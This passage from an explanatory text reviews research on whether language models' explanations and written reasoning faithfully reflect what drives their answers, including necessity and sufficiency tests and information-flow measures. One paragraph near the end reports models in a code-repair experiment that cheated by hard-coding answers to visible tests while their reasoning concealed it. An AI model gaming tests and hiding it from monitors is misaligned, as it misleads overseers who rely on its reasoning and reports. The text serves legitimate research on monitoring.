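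An explanation can still be useful when it is not sufficient for the model's prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers help predict the models' behaviour, although 5–15% of the explanations were highly misleading.

### Features that a model cites

The test can be more direct when the model has to pick its reasons from a list. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) gave models two tasks with invented data. In one, the model read a client profile with 18 features and recommended one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt that combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as a jailbreak attempt. Each time, the model also named, in order, the three features that had influenced it most.

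To score a feature's sufficiency, the researchers kept it, removed the others, and ran the model three times. The score is the share of runs that gave the original decision. For client profiles, they replaced the other 17 features with a marker meaning "unknown" and kept the list of advisors. For prompts, they kept the ordinary request. To score a feature's necessity, they changed or removed only that feature and counted how often the decision changed.

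As with other tests that count labels, 1 minus the sufficiency score is the total variation distance from full confidence in the original decision.

The study includes three Claude models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. Each level counts as a separate model, and the table shows averages over all eight.

| | Advisor recommendation | Prompt monitoring |
|---|---|---|
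| Correlation of the stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of the stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An uncited feature beat the weakest cited one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An uncited feature beat the weakest cited one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The models' choices of features were informative but unreliable. In prompt monitoring, they cited jailbreak attempts most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the rating. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose features, reducing the share of advisor recommendations in which an uncited feature was more sufficient than a cited one from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest setting. The order of the cited features didn't improve as steadily.

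The gap between the two tasks exists partly because a client profile has 15 uncited features that could score higher than the weakest cited one, while a prompt has at most one or two. With only three runs per feature, some of the 15 may also score well by luck.

For advisor recommendations, the three cited features had an average sufficiency of only 0.264. However, the test kept one feature at a time. An explanation that cites age, assets and financial goals may mean that the three together led to the recommendation, and no run kept all three. As with "never dull", parts that are weak alone can be sufficient in combination. Another weakness is that the test filled 17 of the 18 fields with "unknown". Pawar and colleagues avoided that marker in their main necessity test for advisors because missing values might themselves affect the recommendation.

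### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to monitor them. The candidate explanation is then text that the model itself produced. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) divide each case into a prompt $P$, the written reasoning $C$ and the answer $A$. If the reasoning is faithful, the information that determines the answer passes from the prompt through the reasoning; otherwise, some of it passes directly from the prompt to the answer. Jia et al. propose three measures based on output distributions.

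| Property | Measure | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | $H_q(A \mid C)$ | Lower |
| Completeness | $KL(p(A \mid P,C) \parallel p(A \mid C))$ | Lower |
| Necessity | $KL(p(A \mid P,C) \parallel p(A \mid P))$ | Higher |

$H_q$ is the entropy of the answer when a second model, $q$, is given only the reasoning. Low entropy means that $q$ puts most of its probability on one answer, but that answer may differ from the original. For example, the distributions (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) both have an entropy of 0.11 but favour different answers. The completeness measure is closer to a sufficiency distance with the original output as its target, because it compares the answer distributions with and without direct access to the prompt.

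To get $p(A \mid C)$, Jia and colleagues stop the answer tokens from attending to the prompt. The reasoning tokens still attend to it, so their internal representations can carry information from the prompt that isn't in the written words. A low divergence therefore doesn't prove that a reader could predict the answer from those words alone.

They checked the measures on science questions with an added hint, using only cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Four other language models judged whether the reasoning mentioned the hint's influence. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The entropy measure correctly ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful.

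The KL measure of necessity gave the opposite of the expected result. Hiding the reasoning changed the answer distribution less for Qwen3-8B, whose reasoning was more explicit about the hint. Jia and colleagues conclude that the measure is biased and unreliable on its own. One possible cause is redundancy, because the hint stays in the prompt and a model can reach the same answer without the reasoning. Similarly, a review stays positive without "superb" if "masterpiece" remains.

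The entropy measure's success is modest evidence because the check compares only two models, and a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have a 50% chance of ranking them correctly. Training experiments add some support. On a code-repair task, small models learned to cheat by hard-coding the answers to the visible tests, and after ordinary training their reasoning almost never mentioned it. When Jia and colleagues let only the reasoning tokens directly shape each update, the models still cheated but usually mentioned the hard-coding in their reasoning, and the entropy measure fell.

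On the same task, the KL measure of completeness became unstable when the model was almost certain of its answer. The divergence is then roughly $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the answer's probability without access to the prompt, so it keeps growing as $p$ falls, even when $p$ is already close to zero. Jia and colleagues instead rely mainly on gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and in the reasoning. The gradients varied more smoothly, but they don't test what the model would answer from the reasoning alone.
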